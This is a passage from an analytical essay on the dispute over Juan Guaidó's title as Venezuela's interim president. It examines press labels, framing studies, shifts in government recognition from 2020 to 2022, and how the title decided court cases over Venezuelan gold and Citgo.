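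"Declared himself" and "self-declared" differ in a similar way. The verb describes what Guaidó did on a particular day, so it stays true whatever happened later. The adjective is repeated whenever he is named, and in ordinary English "self-proclaimed" suggests that nobody else has accepted the claim. The Congressional Research Service used the verb and immediately mentioned the governments that had recognised him. The United Nations' political chief, DiCarlo, also used the verb in *Security Council Briefing on Venezuela*, in February 2019. She told the Council that the president of the National Assembly had invoked the constitution to declare himself interim president and that the government strongly contested this, and from then on she called him "Mr. Guaidó". A news digest from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, combined both of the labels his supporters disliked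 in the phrase "opposition leader and self-proclaimed interim President".

For most of 2019, writers could safely avoid the argument about the presidency by calling Guaidó "President of the National Assembly", though Maduro's side rejected that title too because the supreme tribunal had ruled that the assembly had no valid board. The label became harder to use in January 2020, when Guaidó and Luis Parra both claimed the office after pro-government deputies and some dissident members of the opposition chose Parra. Truthdig's *Corporate Media's Venezuela Coverage Goes From Bad to Worse*, a left-wing critique of that month's reporting, calls Parra the new National Assembly president and Guaidó "the opposition leader".

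Some writers used the title but marked it as someone else's. On 4 February 2019, a headline in the Spanish daily El País said that Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, recognised Guaidó as "presidente encargado", with quotation marks to show whose words they were (quoted in Liu 2020, *Crisis de Venezuela*, a study of headlines). *Maduro v Guaido*, from the left-wing outlet ZNetwork, also put "interim president" in quotation marks, but it did so in the writer's own account of the oath and named no speaker, so the marks mostly convey disbelief. In *Washington Welcomes Exiled Political Activist As Venezuela's Ambassador*, Kelemen (2019) avoided calling Guaidó's envoy, Carlos Vecchio, ambassador in her own voice, which would have meant taking a side on who was president. She told NPR's listeners that "the State Department calls him ambassador" and that he represented the leader of the National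 Assembly.

### The State Department's instruction and the conservative complaint

Guaidó returned to Caracas from a foreign tour on 4 March 2019. The next day the American special representative, Abrams (2019), welcomed the return of "Interim President Juan Guaido" in *Third State Department Briefing on Venezuela*. That week Robert Palladino, a deputy spokesman, told diplomatic correspondents that to call Guaidó anything else was to fall into the "narrative of a dictator who has usurped the position of the presidency".

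The Washington Post addressed the question in an article headed "Juan Guaidó, interim president or opposition leader?", which was about as close as an American newsroom came to publishing its reasons for what it called him. The article survives in quotations in a piece attacking it, the Washington Free Beacon's *Media Takes Party Line From the Kremlin on Venezuela*. The Post gave three "complicating factors": only 54 of the world's 190-odd countries, less than a third, had recognised Guaidó; Maduro could still fill the streets with supporters; and the military command still backed Maduro.

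The Free Beacon, a conservative site, replied that any fair reading of the constitution made Guaidó president under Article 233, and that more than 50 democratic allies had said so. The Post's reasons concern recognition and control, not the constitution, while the Free Beacon starts from legal title and treats control as irrelevant, so neither could have persuaded the other with more facts of the same kind. The Post's first reason is its weakest, because no number of recognitions could settle the constitutional question. Its third reason alone would have justified "opposition leader".

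Palladino, by contrast, objected to the effect of the words, regardless of which man was legally president. He spoke for a government that backed Guaidó and was trying to force Maduro from power. A reporter could accept everything Palladino said about Maduro's rule and still have no reason to use his title for Guaidó.

On 5 March, Senator Marco Rubio, a Florida Republican, asked the Wall Street Journal on Twitter why it called Guaidó an "opposition leader" when he headed an elected assembly and more nations recognised him than Maduro. RT, the Russian state broadcaster, reproduced the tweet. Heading the assembly did not make the label wrong, because the opposition controlled the assembly. NPR had combined the two descriptions on the day of the oath by calling him head of the "opposition-run congress". On recognition, Valdebenito and Berríos (2024), in *Crítica a la mediatización de la crisis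 venezolana de 2019*, give 47 governments that recognised Guaidó and 11 that issued statements of non-recognition or non-interference. Rubio was right about the governments that had issued statements, but some 135 members of the United Nations are in neither group.

A day later Rubio objected to "self-proclaimed". He wrote that Russia used the phrase to undermine the constitutional basis of Guaidó's presidency, "And so does CNN", and asked, "Russian collusion?" RT printed this too, in *Lashing out at media over Venezuela, Rubio accuses CNN of 'Russian collusion'* (2019). The Free Beacon made the same comparison at more length, setting a CNN report that called Guaidó the "self-declared interim president" beside one from Sputnik, another Russian state outlet, that called him "self-proclaimed". It also noted that Reuters, CBS, the Wall Street Journal, the Post and NPR called him "opposition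 leader", as did the Chinese state agency Xinhua.

Two outlets can share a phrase because both are describing the same event, and Guaidó had declared himself president in front of cameras. Later in its report, CNN said that most Western countries and regional neighbours now recognised him, a fact that "self-declared" tends to hide. The Free Beacon quoted that sentence and commented, "But not CNN." It could have made the better point that a reader who saw only the headline or the first line would have missed the recognition.

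Ordinary readers made a more careful case against "self-proclaimed". In a letter to the Los Angeles Times, printed under the title *We should stop calling Juan Guaidó the 'self-proclaimed' president of Venezuela*, Enrico Santí called the phrase "misleading and denigrating" because Guaidó had assumed powers that Articles 233, 333 and 350 gave him. Brewer-Carías argued much the same that March. Santí relied on abandonment of office, the weaker of the legal arguments for Guaidó, but his complaint holds without it because the paper's phrase left out the assembly. In the other letter printed under that title, Warren Bratter pointed out that 23 January was the anniversary of the rising that ended Marcos Pérez Jiménez's dictatorship in 1958, which explains the choice of day.

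The dispute resumed in February 2020, when Guaidó attended Trump's State of the Union address. CNN called him the opposition leader, which was an incomplete description, and Senator Rick Scott, another Florida Republican, tweeted that the network should be ashamed and that Guaidó was "the legitimate President of Venezuela. Full stop." The Federalist's *CNN Parrots Propaganda in Labeling Venezuelan President Opposition Leader* (2020) repeated the complaint, extended it to the Washington Post and said that 59 governments recognised Guaidó. It also wrongly said that the National Assembly had declared him president on 23 January 2019. The assembly held no such vote that day and passed its statute thirteen days later.

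### Critics who found the coverage too kind

Left-wing critics of the press attacked many of the same outlets for favouring Guaidó, but seldom mentioned his title. At the end of January 2019, the American media watchdog Fairness and Accuracy in Reporting (FAIR) complained that reporters used "the Venezuelan people" to mean those Venezuelans who agreed with Washington. It quoted an MSNBC correspondent who told viewers that Guaidó "has the legitimacy, but Maduro has the guns". It also objected that the press covered rallies for Guaidó heavily and rallies for the government very little. When the Washington Post wrote that Guaidó had brought hope to Venezuelans, FAIR replied that more than 80 per cent of them had never heard of him.

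That figure is a fair argument against calling him the people's choice, but it has little bearing on "interim president", because under Article 233 the office would go to the head of the assembly even if nobody had heard of him.

The Intercept's 2019 programme *Neoliberalism or Death* plays broadcast clips to show that American media had presented Maduro as a dictator. In one, the correspondent Rich Edson says that Maduro refuses to acknowledge the dozens of countries that recognise "opposition leader Juan Guaidó". Three weeks later, Rubio was treating that label as a concession to Moscow. The Intercept had used the whole sentence as evidence of bias in Guaidó's favour, and it has the stronger case about the sentence as a whole, because "refuses" and the mention of dozens of countries help Guaidó more than "opposition leader" hurts him.

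In January 2020, Truthdig argued that Western reporters acknowledged Guaidó's falling popularity but rarely blamed him for anything, and that they reported corruption allegations against Parra's group while ignoring those against Guaidó's circle. This writer also used "opposition leader" without objection.

One critic on this side, Ditz, did address the title, objecting in *US Officials, Media Falsely Present Venezuela's Guaido as 'Duly Elected President'*, an article for Antiwar.com, that some officials and journalists had begun to describe Guaidó as the elected president. He was not the elected president on anyone's reading of the constitution. He had won a seat in the legislature and then been chosen to chair it, and his supporters' case depended on there being no elected president. Ditz could not tell where the error had started. It may have come from Trump's statement of 23 January,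 in which he called the National Assembly "duly elected" in the sentence after he named Guaidó interim president. A hurried reader could easily have applied the phrase to Guaidó.

Conservatives complained about a label in coverage of Guaidó, while the left complained about verbs, omissions and the choice of whom to interview. These were different issues, so a newsroom could have been wrong on both or on neither. Complaints from both sides therefore don't show that the coverage was balanced, though editors sometimes take them as a sign that it was.

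### What the headline and framing studies measured

Academic work on the coverage settles less of this than its titles suggest. Liu's article, in a journal of the University of Seville, examines headlines about the crisis from the Argentine daily Clarín, El País, the Spanish news agency EFE and Xinhua. It covers the period from the oath until Liu finished the research. The latest headlines it quotes are from May 2019, and the journal received the manuscript that October. Liu describes the method as both qualitative and quantitative, but gives no sample size or counts. The closest the article comes to a quantitative finding is that headlines in El País and EFE contained "Maduro" less often than "Venezuela", unlike those in Clarín.

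Liu finds that each outlet followed its government's position. Clarín, El País and EFE often put Guaidó in headlines and portrayed him as a saviour, while Xinhua gave him little space and presented Maduro as a defender of sovereignty. Liu concludes that the three states' ideas reached readers through the headlines in an "orchestrated" way.

The evidence is weaker than that. Liu quotes five headlines to show that EFE and El País backed Guaidó as legitimate president, but four of them come from El País on 4 and 5 February 2019, when Spain and other European governments were recognising him. A paper that thought the recognition was a mistake would have had to run much the same headlines. A newspaper can also agree with a government for several reasons, including shared opinions and reliance on the same officials, and El País and Clarín are private companies. A single word also proves little.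 Liu counts Xinhua's portrayal of Guaidó as a man who proclaims himself president as part of the agency's negative treatment of him, but uses the same verb, *se autoproclama*, in a neutral account of the oath.

Valdebenito and Berríos, two Chilean researchers, are more open about their method. They looked at 256 news items from the Venezuelan network Telesur, RT, CNN and the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, and closely analysed 12 of them, one per outlet for each of three periods in 2019: 10 to 22 January, 23 January to 22 February, and 23 February to 30 April. They deliberately chose two outlets close to Maduro's government and two opposed to it, and found that the coverage was polarised. That selection made polarisation the likely result, and they state that their results do not generalise.

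The study is still useful on Guaidó's title. Telesur reported that the self-proclamation was illegal because the articles Guaidó invoked did not fit the situation. CNN, which the study groups with outlets opposed to Maduro, described Guaidó as a relatively unknown opposition leader who had declared himself interim president. Rubio complained about this wording and accused CNN of echoing Russia, but the study places CNN on the opposite side from Russia's own broadcaster. Using "opposition leader" and "self-declared" therefore does not seem to indicate sympathy for Maduro.

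Two other works are not evidence about the title, though they can look like it. FAIR's article cites its author's study of more than 500 press articles over 16 years, published in the journal *Race & Class* two days after the oath, but the finding it reports concerns phrases such as "the Venezuelan people" and "civil society". *Comunicación y legitimidad* (León, 2024), a master's thesis at a Mexican university, analyses how Guaidó's team sought legitimacy in his first year through his personal characteristics, domestic politics, diplomacy and the media. León sets the legal question aside and accepts Guaidó's own statements for the purposes of the study, so her use of "interim president" is a stated assumption rather than a finding.

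A count of headlines from a fixed list of outlets, with fixed dates and search terms, would still be useful. It could show how often each outlet used each label, and whether usage changed after the statute of 5 February or after Palladino's rebuke. The count would first have to account for syndication. NPR's reports appear on many local stations' websites, the Post's account of the oath ran in an Iowa newspaper, and the Associated Press story ran wherever subscribers chose to use it, so a simple tally can count one editor's decision dozens of times.

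Even a clean count of headlines would miss the labels used in the text. CNN's report of Guaidó's return used "opposition leader" in the headline and "self-declared interim president" in the text, then mentioned his recognition. A headline count would record only "opposition leader". No count can show why an editor chose a label, what readers concluded from it, or whether it was correct. If nine in ten papers had written "interim president", that would have been good evidence of usage, but not of whether the title was valid under Article 233.

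### The dispute among Wikipedia's editors

Wikipedia's editors had less flexibility than reporters. A newspaper can write "opposition leader" one day and quote somebody saying "interim president" the next, but an encyclopedia has one entry on a person, with a summary box for his offices and their dates, and usually a list of a country's presidents. Editors argued over whether to call Guaidó "acting" or "interim" president, and over how to list two presidents of one country.

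English usage favoured "interim" over "acting". The White House, the United Nations, the Congressional Research Service and the Associated Press all used "interim". There is a case for "acting", because an acting officer normally performs the duties of a post without holding it, which is close to the "take charge" of Article 233. But both words describe Guaidó as president in some form. Choosing between them is mostly a question of translation and doesn't address the objection that he had no claim to the office.

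The second point, whom to list as president, was harder to settle. Listing only Maduro follows effective control but omits a claim that more than 50 governments accepted, while listing only Guaidó follows those governments but omits the man who commanded the army. Listing both without marking the dispute seems fair, but it describes an arrangement that neither side in Venezuela claimed to exist, since each held that there was one president and that the other man was an impostor. Some scholars have nevertheless written of two presidents. Liu describes Venezuela as having two at once, and León, a little more cautiously, refers to the "apparent" exercise of the office by two.

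Writers can explain in a sentence who recognised whom, but a summary box only has space for a few words and a date. Even Guaidó's supporters disagreed about whether his title began on 10 or 23 January.

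## How governments stopped using the title, 2020 to 2022

Most of the governments that recognised Guaidó did so in a dated declaration, nineteen of them in a single text on 4 February 2019. Very few announced that they had stopped recognising him. Over the next three years, many began to call him something else or stopped mentioning him, as he lost any prospect of power and then the parliamentary post his claim depended on.

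### From the failed uprising to the end of the assembly's term

At dawn on 30 April 2019, Guaidó appeared with a small group of soldiers near La Carlota, an air base in Caracas, and called on the rest of the armed forces to turn against Maduro. Leopoldo López, the leader of his party, had escaped house arrest to join him. The commanders stayed loyal to Maduro, and by evening López had taken refuge in an embassy. The failure did not weaken the constitutional argument for Guaidó's title, which had never depended on the army. But the European governments had recognised him so that he could call an election, and after April it was hard to see how he ever could.

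The following January his post in the assembly came into dispute. Armed forces kept him from chairing the session of 5 January 2020, called to elect the assembly's president for the year, according to the European Parliament. Deputies inside the building chose Luis Parra, and opposition deputies re-elected Guaidó elsewhere that day. His foreign supporters accepted the second vote but disagreed about which title it gave him. The Lima Group (2020) welcomed his re-election as president of the assembly "and Interim President of Venezuela", which implied that the vote had filled both posts. The EU's declaration of 9 January 2020 supported him only as "President of the National Assembly". Josep Borrell, Mogherini's successor as foreign policy chief, repeated that wording in June, according to Agence Europe's *Juan Guaidó remains legitimate President of Venezuelan National Assembly, says EU*. The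 European Parliament backed him under both titles, by 471 votes to 101 with 103 abstentions. It also stated that the EU had recognised him as interim president, although the EU has no power to grant such recognition.

The legislative election of 6 December 2020 did more damage to Guaidó's claim. Maduro's supreme court had appointed the electoral commission, although that was the assembly's job, and had removed the leaders of three opposition parties, including Guaidó's. Twenty-seven parties agreed to boycott the vote, according to *Joint motion for a resolution on the latest developments*, put before the European Parliament by López Gil, Montserrat and colleagues (2021). Maduro's party won 256 of the 277 seats, according to Bion's *EU does not recognise new National Assembly now controlled by Maduro regime*.

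Sixty countries rejected the election, according to *The United States Continues to Recognize Interim President Guaidó* (Pompeo, 2021). The new assembly therefore had little standing abroad, but this did not extend the old assembly's term. On 26 December the old assembly's deputies tried to extend it themselves by amending their transition statute to prolong their mandate for a year, or until free elections. They also set up a smaller Delegated Commission (*Comisión Delegada*) to carry on the assembly's work.

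### January 2021, day by day

On 5 January the new assembly took over the Federal Legislative Palace. Guaidó opened a parallel parliament of several dozen deputies. El Comercio (2021) noted that their term had expired. The same day Pompeo, in his last weeks as secretary of state, declared that the United States recognised "Interim President Juan Guaidó as the legitimate President of Venezuela".

The Lima Group (2021) also rejected the new assembly on 5 January, but left out the presidential title. It recognised "the existence of the Delegate Commission" and its board, "led by Juan Guaidó". Less than three months earlier, the group's *Declaración del Grupo de Lima* (2020) had still called him *Presidente Encargado* in Spanish and "President Juan Guaidó" in English. Venezuela was one of the thirteen signatories of the January statement, and Guaidó's government had represented it in the group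 since February 2019. Since his own envoys signed the statement, it is very unlikely that every signatory meant to withdraw the title by omitting it.

The EU followed on 6 January with the *Declaración del Alto Representante de la UE sobre Venezuela* (Council of the EU, 2021). In it, the EU refused to accept the December result as democratic and promised to keep engaging with political and civil society actors, in particular "Juan Guaidó and other representatives of the outgoing National Assembly". The statement does not give Guaidó a presidential title or explicitly withdraw recognition.

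Two news agencies reported the missing title in opposite ways within hours. Reuters' *EU no longer acknowledges Venezuela’s Guaido as interim president* (2021) reported that the 27 governments said they could no longer legally recognise him as head of state, and cited two EU diplomats for the reasoning. AP's *Venezuela opposition scrambles for international legitimacy* also noted the missing title, but quoted an unnamed EU official who insisted that nothing had changed. The official said 25 member states still "support and acknowledge" Guaidó as interim president with a view to new elections, which is almost word for word the formula of February 2019.

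Both accounts can be defended, because "the EU" in these reports sometimes means the bloc and sometimes its members. Individual states had recognised Guaidó, and none of them withdrew that recognition in the text of 6 January. AP's statement that the EU itself had called him "interim president" is harder to defend, because the bloc had called him President of the National Assembly in its declarations of January and June 2020. The bloc therefore stopped using his parliamentary title and replaced it with "outgoing".

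On 7 January the British foreign secretary, Dominic Raab, confirmed that Britain would keep using the interim title. The European Commission's spokesman, Peter Stano, said that all 27 member states had agreed the EU's text, according to Euronews' *EU no longer recognises Juan Guaidó as Venezuela's interim president*. Dita Charanzová, a vice-president of the European Parliament, told Euronews that she did not know why Borrell had made such a statement. When a radio interviewer asked whether Spain still considered Guaidó president, the Spanish foreign minister, Arancha González Laya, avoided a direct answer and referred to the EU's position, The Diplomat in Spain reported.

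The Parliament debated the matter on 19 January. Leopoldo López Gil, a Spanish conservative and the father of Leopoldo López, complained in a statement from the centre-right EPP Group that Borrell's words had "led to ambiguity". The motion he sponsored records that 25 member states have recognised Guaidó but still calls on them to recognise him "unequivocally", which suggests their position was unclear. The non-binding motion passed on 21 January by 391 votes to 114, with 177 abstentions, according to a summary of the European Parliament's *Resolution on the latest developments in the National Assembly of Venezuela* (2021). The Socialists had co-sponsored the January 2020 resolution but abstained this time, and the S&D Group's *S&Ds condemn right-wing attempts to undermine EU consensus on Venezuela* supported Borrell.

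The Council of the EU's *Council conclusions on Venezuela* (2021), from the foreign ministers' meeting on 25 January, call for the freedom and safety of political opponents, particularly the opposition members elected in 2015, "and especially Juan Guaidó", along with other representatives of the democratic opposition. They add that the EU "considers them to be important actors and privileged interlocutors". This description covers all of these people, though most reports applied it only to Guaidó. A Reuters story published as The Christian Science Monitor's *Who’s in charge of Venezuela?* added that the EU states no longer considered him interim president. The conclusions do not say this, but they do not give him any presidential title either. Three days after the meeting, LatinNews wrote that observers had widely taken this omission as another setback for him.

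### The legal reason, and why Washington and London rejected it

The EU published no legal opinion with either text, so its reasoning comes from officials, most of them unnamed. The diplomats who spoke to Reuters said that the interim presidency had no institutional standing now that Maduro had taken control of the assembly. A senior official told Bion, in *EU deem opposition Juan Guaidó a “privileged interlocutor”*, that the 2015 assembly's term had expired under Venezuela's own constitution, and that continuing to recognise it would have "potentially enormous legal consequences", especially for countries in the region. The official did not say what these were, but one possible consequence is that any legislature could stay in office by declaring the next election unfair.

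Borrell later gave the same reason under his own name, in an interview quoted in Rodriguez's *Josep Borrell washes his hands like Pontius Pilate*. He denied that the change was a concession to Maduro and attributed it to the member states' "legal analysis of the situation created after the elections". The article is hostile to him, but the quoted explanation matches what the diplomats had told Reuters.

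On this view, Guaidó held the title as head of the assembly and lost it when the assembly's term ended, whether or not anyone had validly replaced him.

Washington and London had also rejected the December election, and they did not dispute that the title belonged to the assembly's president. The day after the vote, the FCDO's *Venezuelan National Assembly elections, 6 December 2020* (2020), a statement from the British foreign ministry, recognised the 2015 assembly and Guaidó together. Raab's message of 7 January, reproduced by Monitoreamos, said without naming Guaidó that Britain would continue to recognise the 2015 assembly "and to recognise its president as interim president", since the December elections "were neither free nor credible". The two governments disagreed with the EU about whether an assembly elected for five years keeps its mandate when no valid election has produced a successor.

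Pompeo found an "explicit legal basis" for this in the constitution and the amended statute, and cited Articles 195 and 196 for the Delegated Commission. Those articles provide for a committee that sits while the assembly is in recess, which presupposes that the assembly's term is still running. The deputies who amended the statute also extended their own term by doing so.

More seriously, the deputies' argument for staying in office conflicted with their earlier case against Maduro. In January 2019 they had argued that the presidency fell vacant when his first term ended, because the 2018 election was void. In December 2020 they held that a void election leaves the previous holders in place until a valid one. Under that rule, Maduro would have remained the lawful president in 2019, and Guaidó would have had no vacancy to fill. The deputies could reply that Maduro was responsible for both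 bad elections and should not profit from either. That is a fair point about justice, but the constitution's articles on terms of office contain no such exception. The EU's reading at least treats the two cases alike, since it holds that each term ended on time and that a void election gave nobody a new one.

Changing the wording also had much larger practical consequences for the United States and Britain than for most EU governments. Much of the Venezuelan money that recognition had let Guaidó access was in the United States, and a case in the British courts depended on whom Britain recognised.

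### How a title lapses without an announcement

Leaving the title out of the text was probably the only option that all 27 EU governments could accept. Keeping it would have required the consent of states that thought it had expired or, like Italy, had never used it, while explicitly ending it would have required the consent of states that wanted to keep it. The omission committed no government to either position, so each could decide for itself when to stop using the title.

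Spain seems to have dropped the title gradually, without setting a date. The Diplomat in Spain wrote in an article on the renewal of Guaidó's mandate in January 2022 that the Spanish government had "progressively stopped referring to him" as president in charge. A conservative deputy, Martínez Ferro, was still asking the government what it was waiting for. Canada may also have grown quieter. The Canadian Foreign Policy Institute, which campaigned against Ottawa's policy on Venezuela, wrote in a letter for the third anniversary of Guaidó's oath that Canadian officials rarely raised the country any more, although the policy remained in place.

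A government could omit Guaidó's title simply because it had no particular need to name him. On 7 December 2020, sixteen governments of the Americas condemned the legislative election in a joint declaration that does not mention him, but its subject was the vote. The EU's text of 6 January 2021 is better evidence of a change because it names him and describes his position in words that would fit any deputy elected in 2015. The conclusions of 25 January are stronger evidence still. By then, ministers had seen three weeks of headlines announcing that Europe had dropped him, and they did not contradict them even though the Parliament had voted to urge them to do so. 25 January is therefore a safer date than 6 January for the end of the EU's collective support for his claim.

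### Elections in Latin America and the vote in the OAS

In the Americas, the lists of signatories shrank before most governments explained why. Argentina signed the Lima Group's recognition of Guaidó in January 2019 but not its statement of January 2020, a month after the Peronist Alberto Fernández took office. Bolivia joined the group under the interim government formed in November 2019 and was still signing in October 2020. Luis Arce then won the presidency for the party of Evo Morales, an old ally of Maduro, and Bolivia did not sign the statements of December 2020 and January 2021. Four of the sixteen governments that condemned the election in December (the Dominican Republic, Guyana, Panama and Saint Lucia) did not sign the January statement recognising Guaidó's commission. A signature may be missing for mundane reasons, but governments were clearly able to reject Maduro's election without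 endorsing Guaidó's response to it.

Geoff Ramsey of the Washington Office on Latin America, a research and advocacy group, had told AP on 6 January that countries would "cool on Guaido" the longer the stalemate lasted. In Latin America, this happened mostly through the election of new presidents. Peru accepted an ambassador from Maduro in October 2021, under the newly elected Pedro Castillo. Honduras restored relations with Maduro's government in January 2022, when Xiomara Castro became president. Colombia, which had been among Guaidó's closest allies, did the same in August 2022 under Gustavo Petro.

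Unlike Spain's, these endings can be dated, because a government that accepts the credentials of Maduro's ambassador can hardly keep treating Guaidó as president. They also had little to do with the EU's legal reason. The assembly's term had run out long before Castillo, Castro or Petro took office, and their predecessors had kept supporting Guaidó after it ended.

The voting rules at the Organization of American States favoured Guaidó. The votes of 18 members were enough to seat his envoy, Gustavo Tarre, in April 2019. In October 2022 a motion aimed at removing Tarre won 19 votes to four, with nine abstentions, but failed because it needed 24. Tarre kept the seat even though a majority of those voting had turned against him, so the seat alone did not show that Guaidó had lost support.

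### The title in Washington

American officials continued to call Guaidó interim president throughout this period. Antony Blinken, Joe Biden's nominee for secretary of state, told the Senate in January 2021 that the new administration would continue to recognise him. A year later, when the assembly elected in 2015 renewed his mandate, Washington welcomed the decision and again called him interim president. Britain also kept using the title until the assembly itself voted to abolish the post. In a statement by Rutley, *UK Government position on Venezuela*, the British government said it respected the result.

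Washington kept using the title but changed how it dealt with Guaidó. In March 2022 American officials flew to Caracas and negotiated with Maduro. That June Biden hosted the Summit of the Americas in Los Angeles and did not invite Guaidó. Biden phoned him on the way there, and the White House still called him interim president in its account of the call.

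## What the title decided in court

A foreign ministry could stop using Guaidó's title without explaining why, but a bank that held Venezuelan money needed a definite answer about who had authority over that money. Two groups were sending the bank instructions, and it could follow only one.

The largest such dispute concerned the Central Bank of Venezuela (BCV). It had gold worth about $1.95 billion at the Bank of England, and Deutsche Bank owed it about $120 million more under a gold swap contract. Maduro had appointed a president of the BCV in June 2018. On 18 July 2019 Guaidó appointed a rival "ad hoc" board to represent the BCV abroad, using a power that the assembly's transition statute gave him as interim president. His board therefore had a case for instructing the banks only if he was president. The UK Supreme Court's judgment in *"Maduro Board" of the Central Bank of Venezuela v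 "Guaidó Board"* (2021) gives the fullest account of the dispute.

Venezuela's supreme tribunal annulled Guaidó's measures, striking down the transition statute after three days and the ad hoc board after a week. After receiving conflicting instructions, Deutsche Bank asked a London court in May 2019 to appoint receivers and paid the swap money to them. A year later the Maduro Board sued the Bank of England for refusing its instructions, and the Bank asked the court which board it should obey.

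Caracas had been trying to get the gold back for longer than that. Antena 3's *Capturarea lui Maduro ridică o întrebare de miliarde de dolari*, a Romanian summary of reporting by The Guardian, dates the obstruction to 2018. It also cites John Bolton, Trump's former national security adviser, who wrote in his memoir that the British Foreign Office agreed to block the transfer at Washington's request. If so, Guaidó's title gave the refusal a legal basis that a court could accept, but did not cause it.

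### Britain's recognition statement

On 4 February 2019 Jeremy Hunt, the British foreign secretary, announced that the United Kingdom recognised Guaidó as "the constitutional interim President of Venezuela, until credible presidential elections can be held". Since 1980 Britain had normally recognised states, not governments, partly because people mistook recognition for approval. When the chair of the Commons foreign affairs committee asked for the legal basis, a minister, Alan Duncan, called the decision a "case specific exception". He said it was made because the National Assembly had acted consistently with the constitution in declaring the presidency vacant, and because conditions in Venezuela were exceptional.

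British diplomacy changed much less than Hunt's words suggested. The UK Supreme Court recorded that Britain's ambassador stayed in Caracas until 2021 and that Maduro's ambassador stayed in London throughout. The Foreign Office refused diplomatic status to Guaidó's representative, Vanessa Neumann, although she had contact with ministers, including the prime minister.

In February 2020 a judge, Robin Knowles, wrote to the foreign secretary to ask whom Britain recognised as Venezuela's head of state and whom as its head of government. Hugo Shorter, a Foreign Office director, replied on 19 March. He quoted Hunt's statement and confirmed that it was still the government's position, but did not answer the two questions separately. Lawyers call such a reply a certificate, and the parties argued for the next two years over what this one meant.

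### Why English judges follow the government

English courts treat the government's statement of whom it recognises as conclusive. Lord Atkin gave the best-known formulation of this "one voice" principle in a 1939 case about the Spanish Civil War: "Our state cannot speak with two voices on such a matter". Lord Lloyd-Jones, who wrote the UK Supreme Court's judgment, justified it more narrowly, on the ground that whether Britain has recognised somebody is a fact about what the British government has done, so the government is the only authoritative source for it.

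Judges therefore do not ask whether the government chose well, even when the evidence seems to contradict its decision. Lord Lloyd-Jones discussed an older case about Kelantan, a Malay state whose Sultan had agreed to deal with foreign powers only through the British Crown and to follow a British adviser on almost everything except religion and custom. The Colonial Secretary nevertheless certified that Kelantan was an independent state. The House of Lords accepted this in 1924, though Lord Carson remarked that he would have found it very hard to reach that conclusion from the documents.

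Recognition alone does not settle whose instructions a bank must follow, so the Guaidó Board also needed the doctrine of *foreign act of state*. Under the relevant part of that doctrine, an English court does not question the official acts of a foreign state's executive within that state's own territory, even if they were unlawful there. One of the main authorities is an 1848 case in which the House of Lords refused to examine the appointment of a guardian over the property of the deposed Duke of Brunswick. Guaidó had issued his decree from the legislative palace in Caracas, so his side argued that the appointments had taken place inside Venezuela.

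Under the two rules, because the British government had recognised Guaidó as president, his appointments were acts of the Venezuelan state, and an English court could not examine whether they were lawful. A judge could apply both rules without deciding what Article 233 meant.

### From the first ruling to the Supreme Court

Mr Justice Teare accepted the argument in full on 2 July 2020. He held that Britain had recognised Guaidó as head of state since 4 February 2019 and that the court had to treat the appointments as valid.

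The Court of Appeal reversed his decision on 5 October. Lord Justice Males distinguished between the president *de jure*, who is entitled to the office, and the president *de facto*, who exercises its powers. Hunt had plainly recognised Guaidó as president *de jure*. But he had not said that Britain no longer recognised Maduro in any capacity, and his demand that oppression by the "Maduro regime" end implied that Maduro was still in power. Britain also still had an ambassador accredited to Maduro. Males thought it possible that the government recognised Guaidó as the rightful president and, by implication, Maduro as the actual one, and he wanted the court to ask the Foreign Office whether it did.

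In the 1930s, Britain had simultaneously recognised two rival authorities in both Ethiopia and Spain, one as the lawful government and the other as the one in control. The Maduro Board relied on cases from that period to argue that where Britain recognises both, the courts should give effect to the acts of whoever is in control. If the courts accepted this, a finding that Britain still recognised Maduro *de facto* could have won the Maduro Board the gold.

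On 20 December 2021 the UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected the Court of Appeal's approach. Lord Lloyd-Jones found the certificate unambiguous because a judge had asked who the head of state was and the reply had named Guaidó. He held that the Court of Appeal should not have used evidence about ambassadors and other dealings to cast doubt on a clear text. English judges also may not infer recognition from the government's conduct. An express statement by ministers binds the court. Without one, the court must set recognition aside and determine for itself who carries out the functions of government.

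By then the foreign secretary had joined the proceedings and told the court that Britain had not recognised Maduro as head of state, "whether de facto or de jure", since 4 February 2019.

Males described British policy more accurately: ministers dealt with Maduro's officials while denying that he was president. But the legal question was whom ministers had chosen to recognise, and the foreign secretary's answer left the courts nothing to infer. The result still leaves ministers remarkably free. They can keep an embassy with one claimant while issuing a statement that empowers the other to appoint a central bank's board, and judges may not treat the embassy as evidence against the statement.

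### The Venezuelan court rulings

The Guaidó Board did not get the gold in 2021. The act of state doctrine stopped English judges from deciding for themselves that Guaidó's appointments broke Venezuelan law, but Venezuela's supreme tribunal had already ruled that they did. According to the law firm Linklaters' summary, *Supreme Court upholds in part the appeal of the Guaidó Board*, the justices held that the Maduro Board could rely on the tribunal's rulings if they met the usual requirements for recognition in England. They sent the question of recognition back to the Commercial Court.

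When an English court recognises a foreign judgment, it gives effect to what a foreign court has decided. This has little in common with recognising a president. Ministers do not control whether a judgment is recognised, and judges can look at evidence about how the foreign court works. The Guaidó Board claimed that the tribunal had violated due process and that its members were acting corruptly to support Maduro. Males had said in 2020 that an English court both could and must investigate the status of the rulings. Teare had seen a further obstacle, because a court bound to accept Guaidó as interim president could not rely on rulings that assumed he was not.

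The question took another eighteen months to resolve. In October 2022 the dispute was still on its way to a higher court and the assets had not moved, as Fountain Court Chambers' *Permission to appeal granted and relief denied in Venezuela gold dispute* (2022) reported. On 30 June 2023 the Court of Appeal refused to recognise the tribunal's rulings, in circumstances the barrister Prager (2023) called "highly unusual" in *Should the Judgments of the Venezuelan Supreme Tribunal of Justice be Recognised*. The Guaidó Board had now won on both points, six months after the interim presidency ended.

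### Citgo and the Delaware decision

PDVSA owns an American company called PDV Holding, which owns Citgo through another holding company. Whoever chose PDVSA's board could therefore choose the directors of all three companies. The PDVSA board that the opposition appointed in 2019 replaced the directors of the American companies, and directors from Maduro's side went to court to get their seats back.

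Delaware's Court of Chancery ruled against them in *Jiménez v. Palacios* in August 2019, nearly a year before Teare's decision. The judge, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster, held that the president's recognition of Guaidó bound the court, because American law leaves recognition to the president. He then applied the act of state doctrine and accepted Guaidó's appointments to the PDVSA board as valid, so the new board had the right to choose Citgo's directors. Delaware's supreme court upheld the decision in 2020.

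The resemblance to the London case arose because English and American courts drew on each other's decisions. American courts adopted the rule from the Duke of Brunswick's case during the nineteenth century, as the UK Supreme Court noted, and English judges in the 1920s relied on an American decision of 1918. In both countries the title mattered because the executive had accepted it. Under the same reasoning, a court in a country that still recognised Maduro would have had to start from the premise that he, not Guaidó, was president.

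### The gold since 2023
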